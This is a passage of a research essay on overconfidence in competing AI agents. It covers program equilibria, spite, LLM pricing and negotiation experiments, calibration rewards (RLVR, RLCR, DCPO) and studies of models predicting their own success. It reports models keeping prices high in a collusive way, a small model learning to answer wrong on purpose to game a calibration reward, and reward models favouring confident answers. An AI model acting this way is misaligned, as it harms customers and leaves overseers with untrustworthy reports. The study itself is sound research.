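Programs that read each other can do better still. Suppose both firms submit this program: produce 15 if the other firm's program is identical to this one, and otherwise produce 20. Each then produces 15 and earns 450. A firm that switched to any other program would face an output of 20 and could earn at most 400, so neither has a reason to switch. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz named this a program equilibrium. Two visible optimists, by contrast, end up with 288 each. (Customers do worse under the programs, which amount to a cartel written in code.)

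Language models can already read such programs fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked models whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini answered correctly about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

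A neural network's weights are much harder to read than a short program, so full transparency may be unrealistic for AI agents. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), a computer-checked treatment of the theory, includes programs for partial transparency, which weigh several hypotheses about the other program and decide by a threshold vote. A firm could also put a short, readable program between its model and the market, such as one that rejects any price below a published minimum. If rivals can verify that rule, the firm has little reason to want a mistaken agent. A biased agent still has an advantage when rivals can't verify such rules but can learn from its behaviour.

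### Selection for spite

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies worst-case outcomes from AI, has examined a similar problem with preferences. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, define spite as wanting to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. They worry that it would make AI systems more willing to enter destructive conflicts, and describe four ways in which training might produce it:

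- Spite can work as a commitment. Others give way to an agent that they expect to fight even at great cost to itself.
- Harming others can be a direct route to reward, for instance if developers keep whichever agent scores highest in a group.
- A system can learn spite from people, by imitating them or by inferring their preferences.
- Training can produce spite by accident, when a system extends what it has learned to situations where it doesn't fit.

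The first two carry over to beliefs quite well. In the duopoly, an agent that counts each unit of its rival's profit as a loss of half a unit to itself will produce 24 against a rival producing 24, and so will an optimist with a bias of 12. The two would respond differently to other outputs, but the commitment works in the same way. Rewarding the highest scorer in a small group can also favour hidden optimism, which lowers the optimist's profit by 36 and its rival's by 120. A model could learn overconfidence by imitating human writing as easily as it learns vengefulness, but competition would not be the cause.

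The argument for acting early applies less well to mistaken beliefs. Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because they expect agents to protect what they want from later change. An agent has no such reason to protect a false belief about its own abilities, and would usually do better to correct it.

One proposed remedy is to score agents on absolute rather than relative performance, which would also remove the small-group advantage of hidden optimism. Another is to drop training environments in which one agent's aggression makes others back down. That would remove the optimist's advantage in the duopoly but not in price-setting games, where rivals respond to a higher price by raising their own.

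Macé and colleagues also doubt that other agents would respond much to a change in how spiteful an AI system is, because those agents may not know what determines its preferences or may already have committed to a strategy. If they are right, this weakens the case for spite as a commitment and, with it, the case for mistaken beliefs.

### Experiments on pricing and negotiation

Language models respond to their rivals, and how they respond depends strongly on the information they receive. In the experiments in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), two sellers repeatedly set prices for identical products, and the cheaper one gets all the customers. In theory, this drives prices down to roughly the cost of production.

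One type of agent set a price every round after seeing the full record of both sellers' prices, and two of these agents kept prices high. A second type saw only a summary of its own results and revised its pricing plan every 25 rounds, and two of these competed prices down almost to cost. But against standard learning algorithms, the second type took 71 to 72% of the two sellers' combined profit over 2,000 rounds, mostly by undercutting rivals that adapted more slowly. Further tests in a market for similar but not identical products suggested that the information an agent saw mattered more than whether it gave a price or a pricing plan. Hiding the rival's prices and replacing the full record with a summary lowered prices the most, although individual runs varied widely.

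The agents that saw everything sometimes turned down a profitable price cut. An agent that overestimated the benefit of high prices would do the same, but these agents wrote in their notes that they held back because undercutting would lead the rival to charge less in future. About 94% of their notes mentioned such strategic concerns, compared with 34% for the other type. Bichler and colleagues treat the notes as evidence about behaviour rather than a direct view of what the model computes. They didn't ask for numerical beliefs, so the experiment can't show whether the agents turned down price cuts because of foresight or bias.

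Rivals also did not always respond to the language model's high prices in ways that helped it. One standard algorithm that took its rival's prices as an input priced just below the language model and earned 71% of the profit over 300 rounds. The language model cut its prices after about 200 rounds.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is closer to the example of the car seller. Anthropic had copies of its Claude models trade real belongings on behalf of 69 employees, and they made 186 deals in the version that counted. In other versions, some employees got a weaker model without knowing it. The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12.

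Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on its chance of making a sale or on what it paid as a buyer. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because their owners had started with higher asking prices. Those owners may have overvalued their belongings, as the car seller did, or had better things to sell. By contrast, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports that warmth, dominance and planning all affected negotiating agents' performance in a large competition among people who wrote the agents' instructions.

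### Experiments that measure beliefs

A few studies measure what competing agents believe as well as what they do. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had 13 language models each conduct 1,800 price negotiations, and scored the models' reported beliefs about the other side's limit price, urgency and attitude. The strongest models nearly always reached a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how much they gained and how accurate their beliefs were. The other side was a simulator with a fixed policy, so it could react during a negotiation but never learned from earlier ones.

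In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested whether models act on the information they represent internally. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three openly available models to decode information about the opponent or the hidden state of a game. In four of five tests, the decoded information was more accurate than the models' own answers. But choosing the best action given the decoded beliefs would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games, and altering the internal activity to represent a different belief changed the models' actions only weakly. A false belief with so little effect on an agent's actions can't commit the agent to anything. However, the three models are small by current standards, and on medical tasks the decisions of stronger models matched their stated beliefs much more closely.

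Only one of these studies concerns agents' beliefs about their own chances. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models took part in 60 debates and privately stated their probability of winning after each of three speeches. Since only one side can win, these estimates should average 50%. They averaged 73% after the first speech and 83% after the last.

When each model debated a copy of itself, its estimated chance of winning after the first speech averaged 64% when estimates were private and 63.5% when both sides could see them. Visible estimates rose to 74% over the debate, almost as much as private ones, so there was no sign that seeing an opponent's high estimate lowered a model's own. But the debaters could not yield, and their estimates did not affect the result. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may behave differently.

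Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner modelled selection among copies of one AI model. They told the copies to be cooperative, deceptive or purely payoff-maximising, and had them write programs to play against one another. They then used the average payoffs in the replicator equation to calculate which type would spread. In a game about collecting coins, the payoff-maximisers took over. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperators was stable, and so was a population of deceivers. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner varied the agents' goals but did not vary or measure their beliefs.

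None of these experiments gave agents different beliefs about their own effectiveness and then determined which agents survived by their real payoffs. The prediction that selection will favour optimists among competing AI agents is therefore untested.

Researchers could test this by telling copies of one model that their costs were 0, 6, 12 or 18 lower than they really were, having them compete in the duopoly, and repeatedly replacing the lowest earners with copies of the highest. To check that the copies believed the figure they were given, researchers could ask about it in a separate conversation, as Yamin and colleagues did, so that the question couldn't affect play. If rivals had time to adapt before scoring began, the copies with an error of 12 should take over. The copies told their true costs should take over instead if only the first round counted and rivals couldn't see the error.

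## Why scoring only outcomes leaves confidence uncorrected

In most RLVR, no rival adjusts its behaviour to the model's beliefs, so overconfidence brings no strategic advantage. But the reward may not correct overconfidence. Suppose a model answers a question and states how confident it is, and the answer has a 60% chance of being right. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the model's expected reward is 0.6 whether it states a confidence of 60%, 100% or 5%. Saying that it doesn't know would earn 0.

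A reward that scores only outcomes does not penalise any stated level of confidence, but it selects against abstaining, however small the chance of being right. A wrong guess does not by itself show a mistaken belief, because the model may have estimated its chances accurately and guessed anyway.

### Exams that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to explain why language models state falsehoods so confidently. It compares models to students who bluff in an exam that gives no marks for a blank. If two models have the same knowledge, but one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the one that guesses scores higher on any test that counts only correct answers. Developers use such tests to decide which models and training methods to keep.

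The falsehoods come partly from the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Kalai and his co-authors show that a model can produce them even if all its training text is true. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out any that are missing from that text. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the text gives a rough estimate of how much is missing. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. This assumes that the model's probabilities are roughly calibrated, as training on prediction tends to make them. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that the model's probabilities for multiple-choice answers matched its accuracy closely after this first stage and less closely after later training.

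Later training could teach a model to express uncertainty, but the tests discourage this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gives little. They also gave two OpenAI models 4,326 short factual questions. The table adds the score each model would get per 100 questions if wrong answers lost points.

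| | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score if a wrong answer costs 0 | Costs 1 | Costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 | −209.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 | −46.4 |

Judged only on accuracy, o4-mini is better than GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models that errors carried no penalty and that they should guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, at 21.8% to o4-mini's 20.2%.

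*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that benchmarks for AI agents create a similar incentive. One benchmark compares the final state of a database with the correct one, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores as well as one that checked. The paper also cites a finding that some graders give zero both to an agent that stops and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

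A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive, as it did for the agent deciding whether to accept a task. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. The 60% guess has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain.

Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. They tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. Either they overestimated their chances of being right or they didn't properly account for the penalty.

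The researchers also tested a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. It lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 for each error, the safeguard raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52. When the question stated the scoring rule, a version of the safeguard helped whether or not errors carried a penalty.

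A single penalty still can't correct the confidence figure, because the score depends only on whether the model answers and whether the answer is right.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can instead score the figure directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model states an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, and its reward is

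(1 if correct, otherwise 0) − (confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared error is known as the Brier score, and it is a proper scoring rule. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.32 |
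| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

In general, a model that honestly states its chance p of being right has an expected score of p², and misstating that chance by d lowers the expected score by d². Because p² rises with p, the model also maximizes its expected score by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected score of only 0.25.

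The scoring rule has the same effect on one question that varied stakes have over many. With the evenly varied stakes described earlier, where an error in confidence lowered the average score by half the error's square, a model that answers whenever its confidence is high enough earns, on average, exactly half the RLCR reward. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that averaging over many possible penalties for wrong answers produces a reward under which no other confidence figure earns more on average than the honest one.

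Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from many questions, so the model often had to answer without enough information. In a separate experiment, they trained it on mathematics. To measure calibration, they grouped answers by stated confidence, found the gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, and averaged the gaps.

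| | Accuracy on the training task | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading questions** | | | | |
| Before training | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| After RLVR | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| After RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |
| **Mathematics** | | | | |
| Before training | 56.1% | 39 points | 47.8% | 45 points |
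| After RLVR | 72.9% | 26 points | 52.5% | 49 points |
| After RLCR | 72.7% | 10 points | 50.9% | 25 points |

RLCR made the model much better calibrated, with little or no loss of accuracy on the tasks it trained on. RLVR also reduced calibration error on the training tasks, because the model got more answers right while its confidence stayed about the same. On other tasks, accuracy rose less or hardly at all and the error grew, which fits the usual claim that RLVR damages calibration.

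The RLVR model's results on the reading questions are what one would expect if it gave every answer 100% confidence. Its calibration error of 37 points equals its share of wrong answers, and the two are also equal on the other tasks. A right answer was no more likely than a wrong one to have the higher stated confidence. If nearly all the model's calibration error before training was overconfidence, its average confidence was already about 93%.

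After training, the model still had information about which answers were doubtful, but its stated confidence did not reflect it. Although the probabilities it assigned to the tokens of its answers on the reading questions were far too high on average, they ranked a right answer above a wrong one 72% of the time.

Prompting the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a figure reduced the error only from 37 points to 34. The RLCR model's error was 9 points even without such an analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward. But the RLCR model was still poorly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks, where its confidence in answers that contradicted one another could add up to more than 100%.

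### Why RLVR can make calibration worse

Rewarding only correct answers can still change a model's stated confidence, because the same weights produce the confidence figure, the answer and the reasoning, and training changes those weights to get more correct answers. This can happen even if the model writes its confidence after its answer, when the figure can't affect the reward and the update doesn't, on average, directly push it up or down.

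Training that scores only outcomes makes a model's answers less varied. Suppose a model attempts the same question many times and gives answer A in 60% of its attempts. If A is right, training makes it more common until the model gives it nearly every time, and near-certainty is then justified for that question. But the model may also start giving one answer nearly every time to a new question where it would once have split its attempts 60 to 40, even though that answer is no more likely to be right than before.

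Ma, Wen and colleagues (*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, 2026) observed this in Qwen3-8B, a slightly larger open model. During RLVR on mathematics, its average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 88% to more than 98%. They argue that the reward itself causes the collapse. Their proof that every optimal policy always gives the same correct response is too strong, because a policy that divides its attempts among several correct responses earns just as much reward. In the simplest kind of policy-gradient training, however, the correct response that starts out most common becomes even more common relative to equally good ones, with much the same result.

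In these experiments too, whether calibration got worse depends on the measure. Averaged over five sets of problems, overconfidence measured from token probabilities rose from 31 points to 36. Measured from stated confidence, it fell from 43 points to 36, as accuracy improved by 11 points.

A model can also learn to offer several answers. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, reward a model for giving a set of answers with a confidence for each. On medical cases, three answers from this model included more of the plausible diagnoses than three separate attempts by a model with ordinary RLVR training. But the multi-answer model's first answer was right less often, 43% compared with 50% for the ordinary model.

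Training may also discourage expressions of doubt along with abstention, because an attempt that begins with doubt is probably more likely to end in "I don't know", which receives no reward. The training algorithm itself can add to overconfidence. In 2025 Michael Bereket and Jure Leskovec traced overconfidence about random outcomes to a step in Group Relative Policy Optimization that divides each group's rewards by their spread, and found that removing the step fixed it.

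RLVR also has few opportunities to correct overconfidence by chance. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers sampled 64 responses to each question. Nearly all of them assigned the chosen answer a very high probability, so training had hardly any less confident responses to reinforce. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on answers that developers supply, improved accuracy less than RLVR but left the model much better calibrated.

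The same lack of variety limits RLCR. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model learns only from the confidence figures it states during training. If it never states 60%, training can't reinforce that figure, even when it would earn a higher reward. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) proposes instead reading the model's confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens, which training can adjust directly. This improved both accuracy and calibration on mathematics and code.

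### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration conflict when a model is trained with rewards like RLCR's. Their proof concerns an overconfident model whose more confident responses are more often right. For such a model, making correct responses more common raises average confidence, and lowering average confidence makes correct responses rarer. The changes that would improve accuracy fastest therefore work against those that would improve calibration fastest.

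Suppose half of a model's responses are bold, with 90% confidence, and are right 80% of the time. The other half are cautious, with 80% confidence, and are right 40% of the time. The model is right 60% of the time and its average confidence is 85%, so it is overconfident by 25 points. If it gave only cautious responses, its confidence would fall to 80%, but its accuracy would fall to 40%, so its overconfidence would grow to 40 points. If it gave only bold ones, its overconfidence would shrink to 10 points.

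The conflict in the proof comes from holding accuracy fixed while calculating how to improve calibration. It disappears if accuracy can change in the calculation and the aim is to close the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

Scoring confidence may still be difficult in practice, because a single pass or fail is a very noisy measure of, say, a 60% chance of success. In Ma and colleagues' method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), the model writes its reasoning and answer first, then its confidence. The correctness reward adjusts only the reasoning and answer, and a separate reward adjusts only the stated confidence. To reduce the noise, the confidence reward compares the stated confidence with a mixture of the attempt's own result and the success rate of all the attempts in its group. If five of eight attempts are right, for example, the group's rate is 62.5%.

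| Qwen3-8B, average over five sets of mathematics problems | Accuracy | Calibration error of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.4% | 43.5 points |
| RLVR | 57.4% | 37.2 points |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 13.9 points |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 12.8 points |

DCPO's main advantage over RLCR is accuracy, since the two are almost equally well calibrated. When Ma and colleagues stopped separating the two rewards, DCPO's accuracy fell to 57.3% and its calibration error doubled to 25.8 points. On three sets of programming problems, DCPO matched RLVR's accuracy of about 51% and cut the calibration error from 28.7 points to 17.5. RLCR's accuracy was about three points lower.

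These results suggest that keeping the rewards separate helps, but not that calibration has to reduce accuracy. RLCR was about one point less accurate than RLVR in the table, although RLVR reached 60.4% in the runs that measured confidence by token probabilities instead of asking the model for a number. The largest drop in accuracy that Ma and colleagues report for RLCR, from 40.0% to 32.8%, was on a competition with 30 problems, so it amounts to about two problems. Damani and colleagues found drops of less than one point on their training tasks.

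DCPO's confidence reward subtracts the absolute error rather than the squared error, which Tan and colleagues note is not a proper scoring rule. If the target were the result of a single attempt, a model with a 60% chance of being right would score best by stating 100%. Its average error would be 40 points, compared with 48 for stating 60%. Including the group's success rate in the target reduces this problem but doesn't necessarily remove it.

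### Rewards that favour over- or underconfidence

Some rewards for calibration teach a model to give wrong answers on purpose. Suppose developers subtract the squared error of a model's stated confidence from its score but give no reward for correct answers. A model that has a 60% chance of being right and states 60% confidence then has an expected score of −0.24. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0, because the forecast is perfect. Tan and colleagues found that a three-billion-parameter model learned to do this. It got 95% of easy mathematics problems right after training on correctness alone, and 0.03% after training on the squared error alone.

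Adding 1 for a correct answer doesn't solve the problem if the calibration penalty is too large. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, which has no upper limit on the penalty for a confident error, a model scores higher on average by failing on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. This includes the model with a 60% chance. If developers doubled RLCR's squared-error penalty, the threshold would be 50%. RLCR's actual reward has no such threshold, because the expected reward for a calibrated attempt, p², is never negative.

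The same small model seemed to give up selectively on hard questions. On reading questions similar to Damani and colleagues', the logarithmic reward cut its accuracy from 63% to 20% on easy questions and from 21% to 2% on hard ones. It sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

Even when a model maximises its expected reward by reporting its confidence honestly, it can lose different amounts by overstating and understating that confidence. The table shows how much expected reward a model loses by misstating a 60% chance, calculated with Tan and colleagues' formulas.

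| Reward | Loss from stating 80% | Loss from stating 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| One that is easier on overconfidence | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| One that is easier on underconfidence | 0.065 | 0.043 |

If training found the exact optimum, the last three rewards would all produce a model whose stated confidence is 60%. In practice training stops short of the optimum, so the size of the penalties matters. Across three small models, the versions trained on correctness alone were the most overconfident, and overconfidence generally shrank as the reward penalised it more heavily. Accuracy was mostly similar, but on the easier questions in one difficult set of mathematics problems, the harshest reward lowered it from 53% to 33%.

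### Raters who prefer confident answers

Training that rewards only correctness doesn't penalise overconfidence, and training on human ratings can encourage it. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian write that raters tend to prefer confident answers to hedged ones and that the reward model learns this preference. Their evidence is indirect because it comes from research on sycophancy, models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In 2025 Jixuan Leng and colleagues reported more direct evidence that reward models gave higher scores to responses that stated high confidence, whatever their quality.

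Even a small preference among raters for higher stated confidence changes which figure earns the most reward. Suppose developers use the RLCR reward, but raters add a bonus of 0.2 times the stated confidence. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 70% earns 0.35 + 0.14 = 0.49 on average, while stating 60% earns 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48. If the bonus were instead added to a reward for correctness alone, stating 100% would earn the most.

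This selects directly on the stated estimate, so the model can learn to state a higher figure without believing it. But Damani and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Katherine Tian and colleagues in which models trained on human ratings stated confidence figures that were better calibrated than their own token probabilities.

### Choosing the highest of several estimates

An agent can also become overconfident when each of its estimates is unbiased. Suppose it compares ten plans that are all worth 0, and its estimate of each is off by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If it picks the plan with the highest estimate, that estimate will average about 1.5, because it is the one with the largest upward error. The average would be about 0.6 with two plans and about 2.5 with a hundred. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse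 in 2006.

Picking the highest estimate can still be the right choice. If the plans' true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 1 around 0, the chosen plan is worth about 1.1 on average, although its estimate averages 2.2. A careful agent would therefore halve all its estimates. But halving them wouldn't change which plan comes first, so the agent would choose the same plan, and a reward based only on the result can't correct the overestimate.

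The same thing happens when a model chooses among its own answers. Suppose it writes ten answers, each with a 60% chance of being right, and its stated confidence in each varies around 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points. If it picks the answer with the highest stated confidence, that confidence will average about 75%, but the answer will still be right only 60% of the time.

Damani and colleagues tried picking the most confident of several answers from their RLCR model. This improved accuracy because the model's confidence was somewhat informative, but a majority vote weighted by confidence worked better. They also had the model analyse the same answer several times and averaged its confidence scores to reduce random error, which improved calibration slightly.

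Some reinforcement learning algorithms systematically make this kind of overestimate. Q-learning, a standard method, values each situation by its best available action, so at every step it takes the highest of several noisy estimates. In 2010 Hado van Hasselt proposed keeping two separate sets of estimates, one to choose the action and the other to value it. With the ten worthless plans, the second estimate of the chosen plan would average 0. Developers who test ten versions of a model can similarly choose the best version on one set of questions and measure its accuracy on another.

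## How well AI models predict their own success

Training that scores only outcomes does little to teach a model how often it succeeds. Researchers can measure what it has learned by asking it to estimate its chance of completing each task and comparing the estimates with the results. The overconfidence gap is the average estimate minus the actual success rate. Discrimination is the model's ability to give higher estimates to the tasks it completes than to the ones it fails. The usual measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so random estimates score about 50%. A model that estimates 90% for every task and completes half of them has an overconfidence gap of 40 percentage points and no discrimination.

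### Estimates made before starting

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. The newest models were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't work out the solution before giving its estimate.

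Every model was overconfident, although most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would complete from the ones they would fail. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with each step up in general ability. The GPT and Llama families showed no such trend, so greater ability doesn't seem to improve self-knowledge automatically. The prompt can't have encouraged the optimism, because it included a warning that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake and an instruction to think carefully.

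### Choices with money at stake

The second experiment tested whether models act on their estimates. In each run, a model received nine offers of programming work, one after another. If it accepted an offer, a correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. The record of earlier contracts remained visible to the model.

Barkan and colleagues picked the tasks from 271 that all the original models had solved and 193 that they had all failed. Nine contracts, each either solvable or not, can come in 512 sequences, and every model went through all of them. Accepting or declining every contract earns nothing on average, while a model that judged every contract correctly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

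Good discrimination may not help here if all the estimates are too high. Suppose a model's estimate is 90% for every task it can do and 80% for every task it can't. It discriminates perfectly, but if it accepts every task with an estimate above 50%, it accepts them all and earns nothing. If it declined every task with an estimate below 85%, it would earn the full 50 cents.

By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the offers and its profits had risen, although its stated estimates had fallen only a little and its discrimination hadn't improved. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts and made almost no profit.

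No model's average estimate fell to 50%, but a reasonable estimate could have stayed above that. By the ninth contract, a model that had accepted every offer would have seen eight results, typically four successes and four failures. If it had started at 80% and given that estimate as much weight as 20 results, its estimate should have fallen only to 71%. But GPT-4.1's average estimate hardly changed.

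The models' choices were roughly rational given their stated estimates. Each model mostly accepted contracts when its estimated chance of success was above some threshold and declined them when it was below. The thresholds implied risk aversion. For instance, a model that accepts only above 75% acts as though losing a dollar mattered three times as much as gaining one. This caution partly offset the inflated estimates, much as the animal's excess dislike of effort offset its overestimate of the returns.

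The same choices could also come from a model that has no aversion to risk and accepts contracts at exactly the right point, but states 75% when the belief guiding its choice is closer to 50%. The instruction to decline any contract they weren't confident about may also have made the models more cautious. The data therefore show that stated estimates predict choices, but not that the models believe the exact figures they state.

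### Estimates made during and after the work

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. For each task, a model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and after each call it gave a new estimate of its chance of success. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models gathered more information about the task.

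All ten models were overconfident about their own success, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of them, became substantially less so as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail, so their ability to tell the two apart first improved and then fell below where it had started. Models that reasoned at length before acting were no better at predicting their success than the others.

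*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026) tested newer models on harder tasks. It used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the average solution changes 107 lines of code across four files. One copy of a model did the work, and another copy, which could read files but not run code, estimated the first copy's chance of success. The table gives the average estimates at each stage.

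| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work starts | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work, asked whether it is correct | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, asked to look for bugs first | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Actual success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

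The only underestimate in the table is Opus 4.5's average of 17%, ten points below its actual success rate. This didn't reflect better judgement, because its estimates fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded than on tasks that failed, and by that stage its discrimination was 52%, hardly better than guessing. When another copy was shown the finished work, the average rose back to 61%. The estimates probably wouldn't vary this much if the model had one settled belief about its own ability.

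Asking the reviewing copy to look for bugs lowered the estimates by 12 to 15 points. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount whether the work was right or wrong, so the request didn't make GPT better at telling right work from wrong. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more when the work was wrong, but the samples were too small to be sure.

Simple recalibration worked much better for GPT than asking it to look for bugs. Kaddour and colleagues fitted a curve that converts GPT's stated figures into observed success rates. This cut the calibration error of its ordinary reviews from 42 points to 1, while asking for bugs cut it only to 30.

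Estimates can have a calibration error close to zero and still not be useful. GPT would also be well calibrated if it stated its average success rate, 35%, for every task. That would give a Brier score of 0.23, where lower is better. GPT's own estimates scored 0.40 after an ordinary review and 0.31 after a search for bugs. Even the best estimates from the other two models scored worse than stating each model's average success rate for every task would have. In October 2026, *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* reported a similar result on two other sets of programming tasks. Recalibration greatly reduced the calibration error, but the corrected estimates were hardly more informative than the overall pass rate.

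The models also overestimated one another. In a small test with 25 tasks, GPT gave its own work an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own work 72% and GPT's 91%. A bias towards a model's own work therefore can't explain the general overconfidence. Some of it may come from difficulty spotting faults in plausible code, whoever wrote it.

### Measurements from late 2026

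*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) reports measurements for three models whose weights anyone can download. The tasks required an agent to type commands into a computer, for instance to configure a service or repair a program. Before each task, the model estimated its chance of success five times, and the researchers averaged the estimates. They measured actual success over up to 32 attempts per task. The predicted rates below are the measured success rates plus the reported gaps.

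| | Predicted success | Actual success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easier set (100 tasks)** | | | |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 38 points |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 22 points |
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 13 points |
| **Harder set (89 tasks)** | | | |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63% | 22% | 41 points |
| Tmax-9B | 56% | 32% | 24 points |
| GLM-5.2 | 77% | 62% | 15 points |

GLM-5.2 is far larger than the other two models, and the gap between its predicted and actual success is much smaller, mostly because it succeeds more often. On one task, both Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

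The largest gap between predicted and actual success among recent results comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two sessions. They removed the unsuitable ones, leaving 87, for which the model's average estimated chance of success was 61.7%. It settled nine of them (10.3%) between August 12 and September 1, 2026.

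The model's estimates still contained useful information, with a discrimination of 71%. It settled 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. Khaitan and colleagues found that it often mistook a plausible first step for a full proof. One problem it rated at 90% came down to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove.

The 51-point gap probably exaggerates the model's general overconfidence, because the model chose the problems itself. Even if its estimates had been right on average across every conjecture in the field, the highest ones would have tended to be too optimistic, as in the optimizer's curse. These were also problems that mathematicians had left unsolved.

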